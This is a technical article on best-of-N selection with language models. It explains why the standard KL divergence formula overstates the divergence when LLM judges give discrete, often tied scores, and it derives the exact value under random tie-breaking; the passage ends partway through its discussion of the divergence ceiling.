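# How discrete and tied judge scores change the true cost of best-of-N selection

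## Best-of-N selection and the formula for its cost

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without further training. The model writes N responses to the same prompt independently, a judge scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. The judge can be a reward model, which is a network trained on human preferences to score responses. It can also be an LLM judge, which is an ordinary language model instructed to grade responses, typically on a short scale of whole numbers such as 1 to 5.

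Best-of-N selection changes the distribution of a model's responses without changing its weights. The reference policy is the model's ordinary distribution over responses to a prompt, which supplies the N candidates. The best-of-N policy is the distribution of the selected response. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that takes in a situation and returns an action, possibly at random. As *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, best-of-N selection counts as a policy because it takes a prompt and returns a random response.

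The usual measure of the gap between the best-of-N policy and the reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A response's density ratio is its probability under the best-of-N policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that the best-of-N policy produces. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and base 2, which is also common according to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), gives it in bits. Papers on language models mostly use nats and report an average over many prompts, but the divergence is defined for a single prompt.

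*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy example in which a model gives response A or B, each with probability 1/2, and the judge prefers A. With N = 4, the procedure returns B only if all four draws are B, which has probability 1/16. A's probability therefore rises from 1/2 to 15/16, a density ratio of 1.875 with logarithm 0.629, and B's falls from 1/2 to 1/16, a ratio of 0.125 with logarithm −2.079. Weighting each logarithm by how often the best-of-4 policy gives that response yields a KL divergence of 0.589 − 0.130 = 0.459 nats. As N grows, A's probability approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats. The divergence cannot exceed this limit because a response that starts with probability 1/2 can at most double its probability.

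Averaging over the reference policy's responses instead, with the ratios inverted, gives 0.725 nats for the same pair of distributions. Because swapping the distributions changes the result, KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though papers often call it one.

### Why divergence counts as a cost

A judge approximates what people want, and it is most reliable on text similar to its training data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a summarization model by reinforcement learning against a reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to the log ratio between the new policy and the original one. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and from producing text too different from the reward model's training data. Beirami and colleagues add a third reason, that a small divergence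 implies the model has largely kept its original capabilities.

The KL divergence can also be read as a measure of effort. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, in a 2022 post for OpenAI, write that it "measures how much optimization we have done". Their example is a procedure that draws samples until one lands in a chosen subset of responses, then returns that sample. For this procedure, the KL divergence is the negative log of the subset's probability. A subset with a probability of 1 in 100 gives a divergence of log 100, about 4.6 nats, whatever responses it contains. Each additional nat means the subset is about 2.7 times less probable.

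The two readings can disagree. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use divergence to measure how much a policy has been optimized, and they plot how the true reward first rises and then falls as divergence grows. They warn against using divergence to compare different optimization methods, because changes to a policy that have nothing to do with the reward still add to it. Within one method the trends were clean. For best-of-N selection, unlike reinforcement learning, the divergence seems to follow from N alone.

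### Deriving the formula

Each response has a rank u, the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores no higher. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy's responses. If two responses never get the same score, u is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of scores, for the same reason that a tenth of any population is in its bottom tenth.

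A candidate of rank u survives if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower. Each does so with probability u, independently, which makes u^(N−1) for all of them. Any of the N draws could have produced the response in question, so its density ratio is

N u^(N−1).

The same expression is the probability density of the largest of N independent uniform numbers. The largest falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, and differentiating gives N u^(N−1). The textbook chapter *Minima and Maxima* covers such maxima, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) uses the uniform case as a worked example. For N = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely and the median response half as likely. The likelihood is unchanged at a rank of about 0.63.

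The KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio, with the survivors' own density as the weight:

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) · log(N u^(N−1)) du

The logarithm splits into log N + (N−1) log u. The first part is a constant and contributes log N. For the second, integration by parts gives

∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log u du = [u^N log u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(N−1) du = −1/N,

and multiplying by N − 1 leaves

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

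This is the continuous-score formula. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same expression using exponential random variables instead of uniform ones. The results match because relabelling outcomes one-to-one doesn't change a KL divergence.

| N | log N | (N−1)/N | Formula, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 0.636 |
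| 16 | 2.773 | 0.938 | 1.835 |
| 64 | 4.159 | 0.984 | 3.175 |
| 1,000 | 6.908 | 0.999 | 5.909 |
| 60,000 | 11.002 | 1.000 | 10.002 |

Hilton and Gao mention log N as the naive guess for the KL divergence, because best-of-N selection roughly takes the top 1/N of the distribution. This is a decent guess, since by their subset rule a procedure that always returned a response from the top 1/N would have a KL divergence of exactly log N. Best-of-N selection is less reliable, and with N = 4 the selected response comes from the top quarter only about 68% of the time. The formula accounts for this by subtracting (N − 1)/N, which is always less than one nat.

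The formula is attractive because it has no term for the prompt, the model or the judge, and using it doesn't require computing the probability of any response. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the judge's scale changes nothing as long as the order stays the same.

### From a footnote to a standard measure

The formula appears in an appendix to the summarization paper, where Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N selection to stress-test automatic metrics. They drew up to 2,048 summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, kept the best according to ROUGE (a score for word overlap with a reference summary) or one of three reward models, and checked whether people liked the result. They also compared best-of-N selection with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for training. At equal average reward, human labelers found the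 two methods' summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had moved farther from the starting model in KL divergence. In a footnote, they write that the divergence for best-of-N selection can be calculated "analytically" as log(n) − (n−1)/n, but they give no derivation and state no conditions.

A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built WebGPT around best-of-N selection. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser and kept the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers, depending on the size of the model. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Mroueh lists *WebGPT* among the papers that assumed the formula, but the paper doesn't contain it. *WebGPT* does report the divergence at which each reinforcement learning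 run stopped, which was about 12 nats for the largest model. The formula gives a much lower divergence, 3.2 nats, for best-of-64.

Hilton and Gao's post paired the formula with an efficient estimator of the true reward from the *WebGPT* appendix, so that anyone with a batch of scored samples could study how the true reward changes as optimization increases. It used the largest WebGPT model as the example. The post also noted that in settings such as summarization, OpenAI's reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats of divergence before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-N selection would need N near 60,000 to get there. Gao and colleagues later ran best-of-N selection at that scale, using the formula to compute the divergence and citing the summarization appendix for it.

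Other papers then adopted the formula. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives it as the way to evaluate "the degree of optimization" and presents it as a definition in its background section. Beirami and colleagues name six papers that treat the formula as exact, and they show that in general it is only an upper bound.

### No point masses, but in which distribution?

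Hilton and Gao state in a parenthesis that the formula is exact as long as the distribution "has no point masses", meaning single outcomes with probability greater than zero. Their post initially defines the distribution over a sample space, such as the set of possible question–answer pairs, so the natural reading is that no individual response may have positive probability.

No language model strictly meets that condition, because its responses are finite strings from a finite vocabulary and every string it can write has some probability. The condition nearly holds for long free-form answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has probability above δ, the formula is close to right whenever N²δ is much smaller than 1, because the same text then hardly ever appears twice among the N draws. With N = 64, δ must be far below 1 in 4,096, which is usually true by a wide margin when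 responses are a few paragraphs of ordinary prose.

That result also assumes that no two different responses get the same score. Beirami and colleagues call their assumptions "fairly non-restrictive", and for a reward model this one is. Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model by adding a layer to a language model to output a single real number, and two different summaries will almost never get the same number. WebGPT's labelers could mark two answers "equally good", but the reward model trained on their labels still output a real number. An LLM judge with five possible scores must give at least two of any six different responses the same score, which breaks the assumption.

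A condition on the responses does not fix this, because selection depends only on the score. Suppose a model never writes the same text twice, so that its responses have no point masses, and a judge passes half of them. Best-of-4 selection with ties broken at random then returns a passing response with probability 15/16. It multiplies the density of every passing text by 1.875 and that of every failing text by 0.125. These are the same density ratios as in the two-response example, so the divergence is again 0.459 nats, while the formula gives 0.636. At N = 64 the formula gives 3.175 nats, but the true divergence is still below 0.693.

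With a pass/fail judge, the rank u takes only two values, 1/2 for a fail and 1 for a pass, so it isn't uniform and the first step of the derivation fails. The next step also fails, because a passing response no longer has to outscore the other three candidates to be selected. It can tie with some of them and win the random draw.

The scores must therefore have no point masses, meaning that no single score may have positive probability. If a judge always gives the same text the same score, this is stronger than requiring that no single text have positive probability, because any text that can recur makes its score recur too. Later papers place the condition on the scores. Mroueh's proof of exact equality requires a reward whose cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. The rank argument requires only continuity, so it still holds if there are gaps in the range of scores.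 Balasundaram and Rameshwar, who still used the formula to set their divergence budget in 2026, assume that independent samples have distinct rewards with probability 1, and they note that real language models have discrete outputs.

An integer judge is far from meeting that condition. Suppose that, for some prompt, an LLM judge gives ordinary responses the scores 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. Two responses picked at random then tie with probability 0.275, the sum of the squares. Two or more candidates share the highest score about 48% of the time among four candidates, and about 89% of the time among 16. Something other than the score must then decide which response the user sees, such as a random draw, the order of the candidates in a list or a second criterion. The formula doesn't account for these ties, which leaves open how large the divergence is under such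 a judge and how much it depends on the way ties are broken.

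## How often LLM judges give tied scores, and what the ties hide

A judge using a 0–100 scale can give 101 different scores, but it may use only a few dozen and give most responses one of the same handful. The number of scores available is therefore a poor guide to how often scores tie. The number of different scores the judge uses is also a poor guide, because it counts a score given once the same as one given thousands of times.

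The five-level judge's pairwise tie rate of 0.275 is the sum of p_k² over all levels, where p_k is the probability that a response to the prompt scores k. With K levels, the rate is at least 1/K, and it equals 1/K only if the judge uses every level equally often. The inverse of the tie rate can therefore serve as an effective number of levels. For this judge, it is 1/0.275, or about 3.6, so the five-point scale separates pairs about as well as 3.6 equally used levels would.

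Ties for first place, where two or more of the N candidates share the highest score, harm best-of-N selection most. The chance that one candidate scores k and the rest score lower is N p_k F_{k−1}^(N−1), where p_k is the chance that a candidate scores k and F_{k−1} is the chance that it scores below k. Summing this over the levels and subtracting from 1 gives the chance of a tie for first place, which for the five-level judge is 48% at N = 4 and 89% at N = 16.

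The pairwise tie rate does not determine how often candidates tie for first place. Reversing the example's probabilities gives a strict judge, which assigns scores of 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.20, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The pairwise tie rate is still 0.275, but ties for first place drop to 35% with four candidates and 49% with 16. Ties below the highest score do not affect which response is selected, but a lenient judge whose scores cluster near the top of the scale leaves many choices to the tie-breaking rule.

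### What judges do with a long scale

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, gave three LLM judges the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts and varied only the format of the judges' answers. In three of the five formats, the judge saw one response at a time. The table shows the range across the three judges. Its last column gives the share of prompts on which the judge's top-scored response was one that GPT-4 had rated best. A random pick would match one of GPT-4's best-rated responses 36% of the time.

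| Format | Pairwise ties | Effective levels | Top score tied | Agrees with GPT-4's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The 0–100 scale has twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. The judges used 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and the share of their scores that were multiples of five ranged from 75% to 99.6%. The number of values used also depends on the size of the pool. When Gondara and colleagues recounted on a third of the pool, it fell from 37 to about 28, while the effective number of levels hardly changed.

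The pairwise rates in this table come from pairs drawn from the whole pool, so the two responses usually answer different prompts. Answers to the same prompt tie more often. Suppose a judge gives every answer to an easy prompt a 5 and every answer to a hard prompt a 3, and half the prompts are easy. Two responses from the whole pool then tie half the time, but two answers to the same prompt always tie. More generally, if draws are independent, the average tie rate within prompts is never lower than the rate implied by the pooled score distribution, because a tie rate is a sum of squared probabilities and squaring is convex.

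The gap between pooled and same-prompt tie rates can be large. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. On the same prompt, 66.5% of pairs tied, several times the pooled rates in the table for the same kind of scale. Pooling probably explains much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the two experiments used different judges and candidates. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, leaving only 26% for differences among answers to the same prompt.

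Gondara and colleagues conclude that the tie rate depends almost entirely on the scoring format. Across their 15 combinations of judge and format, format accounted for 97% of the variation in pooled tie rates and the judge for 0.4%. They acknowledge that this is partly arithmetic, because a judge that can only accept or reject must tie at least half the time. When they measured only ties above each format's minimum, format accounted for 54% of the variation, and a residual that reflects how each judge uses each scale accounted for 41%.

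Landesberg also compared five judges on a single 0–100 scale, using a 500-prompt sample. Four tied on 55% to 61% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, but GPT-5.2 tied on only 25%. The format seems to set a minimum tie rate and a typical range, but a good judge can tie much less often than others on the same scale.

### What ties cost a selector

Landesberg measures a judge's usefulness by its recovery rate, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge delivers. Suppose four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, and the best pick gets 0.90. A judge that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, so its recovery on that prompt is zero.

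Over the 5,000 prompts, with ties broken at random, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for chance. "Best" means best by the dataset's reference score, which is only a proxy for quality. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with that reference overall, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 within prompts.

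According to Landesberg, if quality and judge noise followed normal distributions and scores never tied, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27%. By that benchmark, ties and all other departures from these assumptions account for six percentage points of the shortfall, and a weak signal accounts for the rest. This probably understates the effect of ties, because rounding scores to a few values also lowers the correlation itself. In Landesberg's simulation with a fixed amount of judge noise, recovery fell from 57.6% with continuous scores to 54.9% with 20 bins and 40.8% with five. Using 20 levels instead of continuous scores therefore lowers recovery only slightly if the judge uses all 20.

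Landesberg reports that GPT-5's top two scores were equal on 99% of prompts in a 500-prompt subsample, and attributes this to having only 20 or so score values for four candidates. Coarseness alone can't explain the figure, since 20 equally used levels would produce a tie for first in only about 10% of independent sets of four. Ties this frequent can arise when scores crowd at the top. For example, a judge that gave 79% of answers one high score and the rest one lower score would have a pairwise tie rate of 66.5%, like GPT-5, and would tie for first place 97% of the time. Such a judge can still help a little by discarding some of the weaker candidates before chance decides among the others, which would explain how GPT-5 achieved any recovery at all.

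None of these tie rates can be used directly in a formula for best-of-N selection, because the formula assumes that all candidates come from the reference policy. Landesberg's candidates came from several policies, with two from Llama-3.3-70B under one set of instructions, one from the same model with another system prompt, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. If two models' answers get score k with probabilities p_k and q_k, a pair with one answer from each ties with probability Σ p_k q_k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the geometric mean of the two models' own tie rates, so a mixed pool tends to have fewer ties than repeated draws from a single model.

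A pilot by Landesberg found a similar pattern. It used four fresh responses from Llama-3.3-70B to each of 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores. The tie rate was 69.4%, compared with 57.8% for the same judge on the mixed candidates. Recovery was 2.2%, so the judge was barely better than a random pick. These numbers are rough with only 24 prompts, and Landesberg treats them as preliminary.

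*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) provides larger evidence on candidates from a single model. It introduces JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges as selectors. For each question in math, coding and instruction following, one model wrote ten responses, nine sampled at random and one that was its most likely output. Judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters then rated each response from 1 to 5. The judges were too lenient. They often gave a large share of the ten responses a 4 or a 5, and the most lenient gave all ten the same high score.

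Zhou and colleagues kept every response that tied for first and calculated the worst, average and best results a tie-breaking rule could have produced. If three responses share the top score and two of them are correct, the three figures for that question are 0, 2/3 and 1. Across whole datasets, the results ranged from very poor to nearly the best any selector could have achieved with those ten responses. The tied groups must therefore have mixed many right and wrong answers.

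### Reading the judge's hesitation

Many of these ties arise when the pipeline turns the judge's output into a number. A language model assigns a probability to every score it could give, but greedy decoding, which Gondara and colleagues used throughout, keeps only the most likely one. For example, a judge might put 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for one response, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 for another. Greedy decoding gives both responses a 4, even though their expected scores, which weight each possible score by its probability, are 4.4 and 3.6.

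Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two approaches with four judge models on RewardBench and MT-Bench, which contain pairs of responses and human verdicts on which is better. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without first writing out its reasoning, using the expected score raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%.

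Nearly all of that gain comes from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. Ranking those pairs by expected score was correct 72% of the time, a 22-point improvement. Since they make up 17% of all pairs, this raises overall accuracy by 3.7 points, close to the observed four. On the pairs that didn't tie, the two methods were about equally accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller judge, 35% of pairs tied, and ranking them by expected score was correct 69% of the time.

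A finer scale reduced ties less reliably. When Wang and colleagues went from 9 points to 99, the tie rate for Llama's most likely scores fell from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%. The models still assigned more probability to round numbers. In one setting, GPT-4o gave a multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and its immediate neighbors 0.002. The finer scale did help when Wang and colleagues rounded the expected score to a whole number, lowering GPT-4o's tie rate from 16% to 3%.

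The same pattern appears with AI agents. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Whole-number scores tied in 26.7% of comparisons, which they round to 27% and quote as the tie rate of ordinary judges. Averaging 16 evaluations cut this to 5.5%, and expected scores never tied. The accuracy test paired a successful run with a failed run at the same task, so a tie there can't reflect equal quality. One evaluation with expected scores was about as accurate as the average of 16 whole-number evaluations.

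Kwok and colleagues also evaluated one pair of runs 100 times. Both agents had sped up a slow database query, but only one had properly checked that the new query returned the same results. On a 1–5 scale, the judge tied the runs 88 times and scored the properly checked run higher 12 times. Expected scores on the same scale ranked that run higher 69 times and the other run higher 31 times. If the 12 clear verdicts stayed correct, expected scores broke 57 of the 88 ties correctly, or 65%. That is better than chance, but the whole-number scores had never favored the wrong run. A 20-point scale raised the number of correct verdicts to 77.

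An expected score can replace the whole-number score or only break its ties, and the two uses lead to different best-of-N policies. Both require token probabilities, which some providers withhold. The expected score also adds less information when the judge reasons in writing before scoring. In the GPT-4o tests on RewardBench, written reasoning cut the average spread of the score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1, because the reasoning mostly determines the score before the model gives it.

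Repeated sampling draws on the same information without needing token probabilities. When Landesberg averaged five independent GPT-5 scores per response, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts in the subsample, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Asking for a comparison instead

A judge that gives two responses the same score may still pick one when it compares them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs with the same GPT-5 judge, which could answer A, B or tie. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in this best-of-2 setting rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs in which one response was deliberately bad, which inflates both recovery figures. The two figures are still comparable because they come from the same pairs.

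Results with more candidates are mixed. Landesberg built rankings of four candidates from existing comparisons, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%, though almost no prompt had all six comparisons. In a smaller test that ran all six on every prompt, single ratings did better than pairwise judging. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, single ratings recovered 26.2% and pairwise judging 12.3%, while using 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, single ratings recovered 79.8% and pairwise judging 68.6%. The 79.8% is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 21.0% on the main benchmark, so either 40 prompts are too few or the two setups differed in some way that matters.

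Zhou and colleagues found that pairwise judging beat single ratings on every JETTS dataset except one coding set, but it requires 45 comparisons for ten candidates instead of ten ratings. On coding problems, the selected response was usually worse than the one the model would have given without selection.

A judge can also produce few ties without choosing better answers. Gondara and colleagues' fifth format was a tournament in which the judge compared every pair of answers to a prompt, and it left the top score tied on only 4% to 10% of prompts. Yet for all three judges, the tournament agreed with GPT-4's favorites less often than 0–100 scores did. The judges were partly reacting to position. Nemotron, the weakest of the three, declared a tie in only 42% of comparisons between identical responses, and it heavily favored whichever came first. The tournament always listed candidates in the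 same order, and Nemotron chose the first of four on 67.5% of prompts, whereas a random tie-break would not have favored any position.

### A scale can suit grading and still select badly

One finding, however, seems to favor short scales. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They compared the average human rating with the average model rating using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of numbers match exactly. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

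The result doesn't show that coarse scores are better, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale to separate the numeric range from the number of levels. A rater could answer 3.7 out of 5, for example. The margin over 0–100 is also small, and the order changes between benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended chat questions, 0–10 came out ahead.

Even a large advantage in this kind of agreement would be weak evidence of better selection. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores lies between prompts. A judge that gave every answer the average reference score for its prompt would therefore have a correlation with the reference of 0.90, the square root of 0.81, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5. Its intraclass correlation would be about the same as its correlation. Yet it would tie every pair of answers to the same prompt, so it would recover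 none of the possible gain over picking at random.

Rounding also does less harm in grading than in selection. Someone comparing two models over a thousand prompts averages a thousand scores, and most of the rounding error cancels. A best-of-N selector makes a separate decision for each prompt, so if rounding gives the two best candidates the same score, the selector can't use scores on other prompts to tell them apart.

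Common measures of ranking quality can mislead too. In Gondara and colleagues' experiment, the accept-or-reject format scored highest for two of the three judges on Kendall's τ_b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties. They explain why with a judge that accepts responses a and b and rejects c, when a is better than b and b is better than c. The judge's τ_b is about 0.82, but a selector using its verdicts picks a only half the time. Its score on τ_a, a simpler measure that gives no credit for tied pairs, is 0.67. For the two stronger judges, the 0–100 format scored highest on τ_a and accept-or-reject scored lowest.

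### Real differences and near-equality

Some ties are correct. For example, if only correctness counts, two right answers to a math problem deserve the same score, and choosing between them at random loses nothing. The question is how many ties are like this.

In Landesberg's main benchmark, GPT-5's scores tied on 66.5% of pairs and the reference scores on only 16.1%, so most of GPT-5's ties were on pairs that the reference scores separated. In the pairwise test, GPT-5's single ratings tied on about 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs, and the reference scores differed on 3,662 of those, or 87%. When GPT-5 compared these 3,662 pairs directly, it almost always chose one response, and it agreed with the reference in 78.5% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart, so some of the ties had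 hidden large differences.

These figures probably overstate how much ties hide in ordinary best-of-N selection. Landesberg's pairs mostly compare different models or different instructions. The other benchmarks leave out close calls. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on MT-Bench only where the human judges were unanimous, and Kwok and colleagues compared successes with failures. Repeated draws from one model are more alike, and on an open-ended request many of them may be about equally good. A reference score with many decimal places will still rank them, but part of that ranking is noise.

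Gondara and colleagues' training experiment is a reason not to assume that more ties always mean worse results. They used one judge's scores in each format to choose training data, keeping the best response per prompt and then the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They fine-tuned 66 versions of a small model on these selections and several baselines, then had four other judges evaluate the models' answers to 300 new prompts. When half the prompts were kept, models trained on data chosen by 1–5 scores beat those trained on randomly chosen data under all four judges, with win rates 5 to 11 points higher. But no format beat another under more than one judge, even though two formats' selections shared only about 2% of their examples at the 10% cutoff.

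The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about three to five points, and accept-or-reject data did worse than 1–5 data in all twelve comparisons. Gondara and colleagues therefore say that their failure to find a ranking of the formats doesn't show that the formats are equivalent. Choosing a second-best response also matters less in training than in best-of-N selection, because a model that learns from hundreds of good responses loses little if some were second best, whereas a best-of-N user sees only one response.

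When candidates differ in kind or in correctness, most ties hide a real difference, and the same judge can often find it through expected scores or a direct comparison. The range of outcomes in JETTS shows that this also holds for responses from a single model when answers can be right or wrong. For open-ended prompts with a single model, the only direct evidence here is Landesberg's 24-prompt pilot, which is too small to show what share of ties are between equally good responses.

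## The exact divergence when ties are broken at random

The two-response example from Beirami and colleagues amounts to a fair coin. Heads scores 1, tails scores 0, and best-of-N selection returns tails only if all N flips come up tails, which has probability b = 2^−N. The density ratio is then 2b for tails and 2(1 − b) for heads, and the KL divergence is

b log(2b) + (1 − b) log(2(1 − b)) = log 2 − h(b).

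Here h(b) = −b log b − (1 − b) log(1 − b) is the binary entropy, which measures in nats how uncertain an event of probability b is. With a single flip, b is 1/2, the entropy is log 2 and the divergence is zero, as it should be when there is nothing to select from. Each extra flip halves b, so the entropy soon becomes negligible. At N = 8 the divergence is 0.668 nats, already close to its upper limit of log 2, or 0.693. The continuous-score formula passes that limit at N = 5, where it gives 0.809 nats, and grows without bound as N increases.

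Two tied heads are the same response, so it doesn't matter which one the user gets. An LLM judge also gives different responses the same score, and then the tie-breaking rule becomes part of the best-of-N policy. The simplest rule is to choose uniformly at random among the candidates with the highest score. Under that rule, and with a judge that always gives the same text the same score, the divergence depends only on N and the probabilities of the score levels.

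### Counting the rivals that tie

With continuous scores, a candidate survives only if it outscores all N − 1 rivals. With an integer judge, a candidate that scores k can also survive by tying with some rivals and winning the draw. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out its chances by counting those rivals. If t of them also score k and the rest score lower, the candidate wins the draw with probability 1/(t + 1). Writing C(N−1, t) for the number of ways to choose which t rivals tie, its overall chance of survival is

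Σ_t C(N−1, t) · p_k^t · F_{k−1}^(N−1−t) · 1/(t + 1),

where t runs from 0 to N − 1. Any of the N draws could have produced the response, so its density ratio, w_k, is N times this sum.

Take the five-level judge, which gives scores 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20, and a response that scores 5 in a set of four. All three rivals score lower with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and the response then wins outright. Exactly one rival ties with probability 0.384, two with probability 0.096 and all three with probability 0.008. The response therefore survives with probability

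0.512 + 0.384/2 + 0.096/3 + 0.008/4 = 0.738,

and its density ratio is 4 × 0.738 = 2.952. If scores of 5 never tied with each other, the best of these responses would be four times as likely as before. Under this judge, no response gains more than a factor of 2.952.

The sum has a closed form, because N/(t + 1) times C(N−1, t) equals C(N, t+1). Multiplying the sum by N therefore gives the binomial expansion of (F_{k−1} + p_k)^N without its F_{k−1}^N term, divided throughout by p_k. Since F_{k−1} + p_k is F_k, the density ratio is

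w_k = (F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N) / p_k.

The same result also has a shorter derivation. The highest score in the set is k if all N candidates score k or less but not all of them score below k, which has probability F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N. Breaking ties at random divides that probability among the responses at level k in proportion to their original probabilities, so the probability of each changes by the same factor, (F_k^N − F_{k−1}^N)/p_k. Beirami and colleagues have the same difference of powers in their lemma on the best-of-N policy, but for single responses, because they assume that every response has a different score. Schweisthal and colleagues state their main result under the same assumption. Their counting argument doesn't need it, because it uses the probability that a rival has the same score, whatever the rival's text.

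When no scores tie, a response of rank u has density ratio N u^(N−1). With ties, w_k is the average of this ratio over the ranks from F_{k−1} to F_k. For N = 4, the continuous ratio rises from 2.048 at rank 0.8 to 4 at rank 1. If a judge gives all the responses in this range a 5, it can't favor the best of them over the worst, so they all get the average, 2.952. As the score levels get narrower, the average approaches the continuous ratio at a single rank.

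### From ratio to divergence

Under the best-of-N policy, the selected response comes from level k with probability p_k w_k, and every response at that level has density ratio w_k. The average log ratio is therefore

KL = Σ_k p_k w_k log w_k.

This is also the KL divergence between the score distribution of the selected response and that of an ordinary response. It depends on the texts only through their scores, so the number of different texts at each score level doesn't affect it. This is why a judge that passes half of all responses gives the same divergence as the coin.

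For the five-level judge at N = 4, the calculation runs as follows.

| Score | Ordinary probability | Best-of-4 probability | Density ratio | Contribution, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.000006 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | −0.0026 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.0251 | 0.100 | −0.0577 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.3840 | 0.960 | −0.0157 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.5904 | 2.952 | 0.6391 |

The contributions add up to 0.563 nats, compared with 0.636 from the formula. Almost all of the positive part comes from responses that score 5. Responses that score 4 are about as likely as without selection, because they are often selected when no candidate scores 5 and never selected otherwise.

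An error of 0.07 nats would hardly matter in practice, but the error grows quickly with N, as the next table shows for the same judge. The table also gives the chance of a tie for the highest score and the average number of candidates with that score, including cases with no tie.

| N | Exact divergence | Formula | Formula too high by | Winner scores 5 | Tie for first | Average number at the top |
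|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.636 | 13% | 59.0% | 48.5% | 1.68 |
| 16 | 1.462 | 1.835 | 26% | 97.2% | 88.7% | 3.43 |
| 64 | 1.609 | 3.175 | 97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.609 | 5.909 | 267% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 200 |

Going from 16 candidates to 64 increases the exact divergence by 0.15 nats, compared with the 1.34 nats the formula gives. Going from 64 to 1,000 increases it by about 0.00001 nats, compared with 2.73 from the formula.

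### The ceiling

The exact divergence stops growing because the judge runs out of scores to give. With enough candidates, at least one almost certainly scores 5, and the winner is then a random response from among those that score 5. Such responses made up a fifth of the reference policy and now make up all of the best-of-N policy, so each is five times as likely as before. The divergence therefore approaches log 5, or 1.609 nats. For any judge with tied scores, the limit as N grows is

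log(1 / top-level mass),

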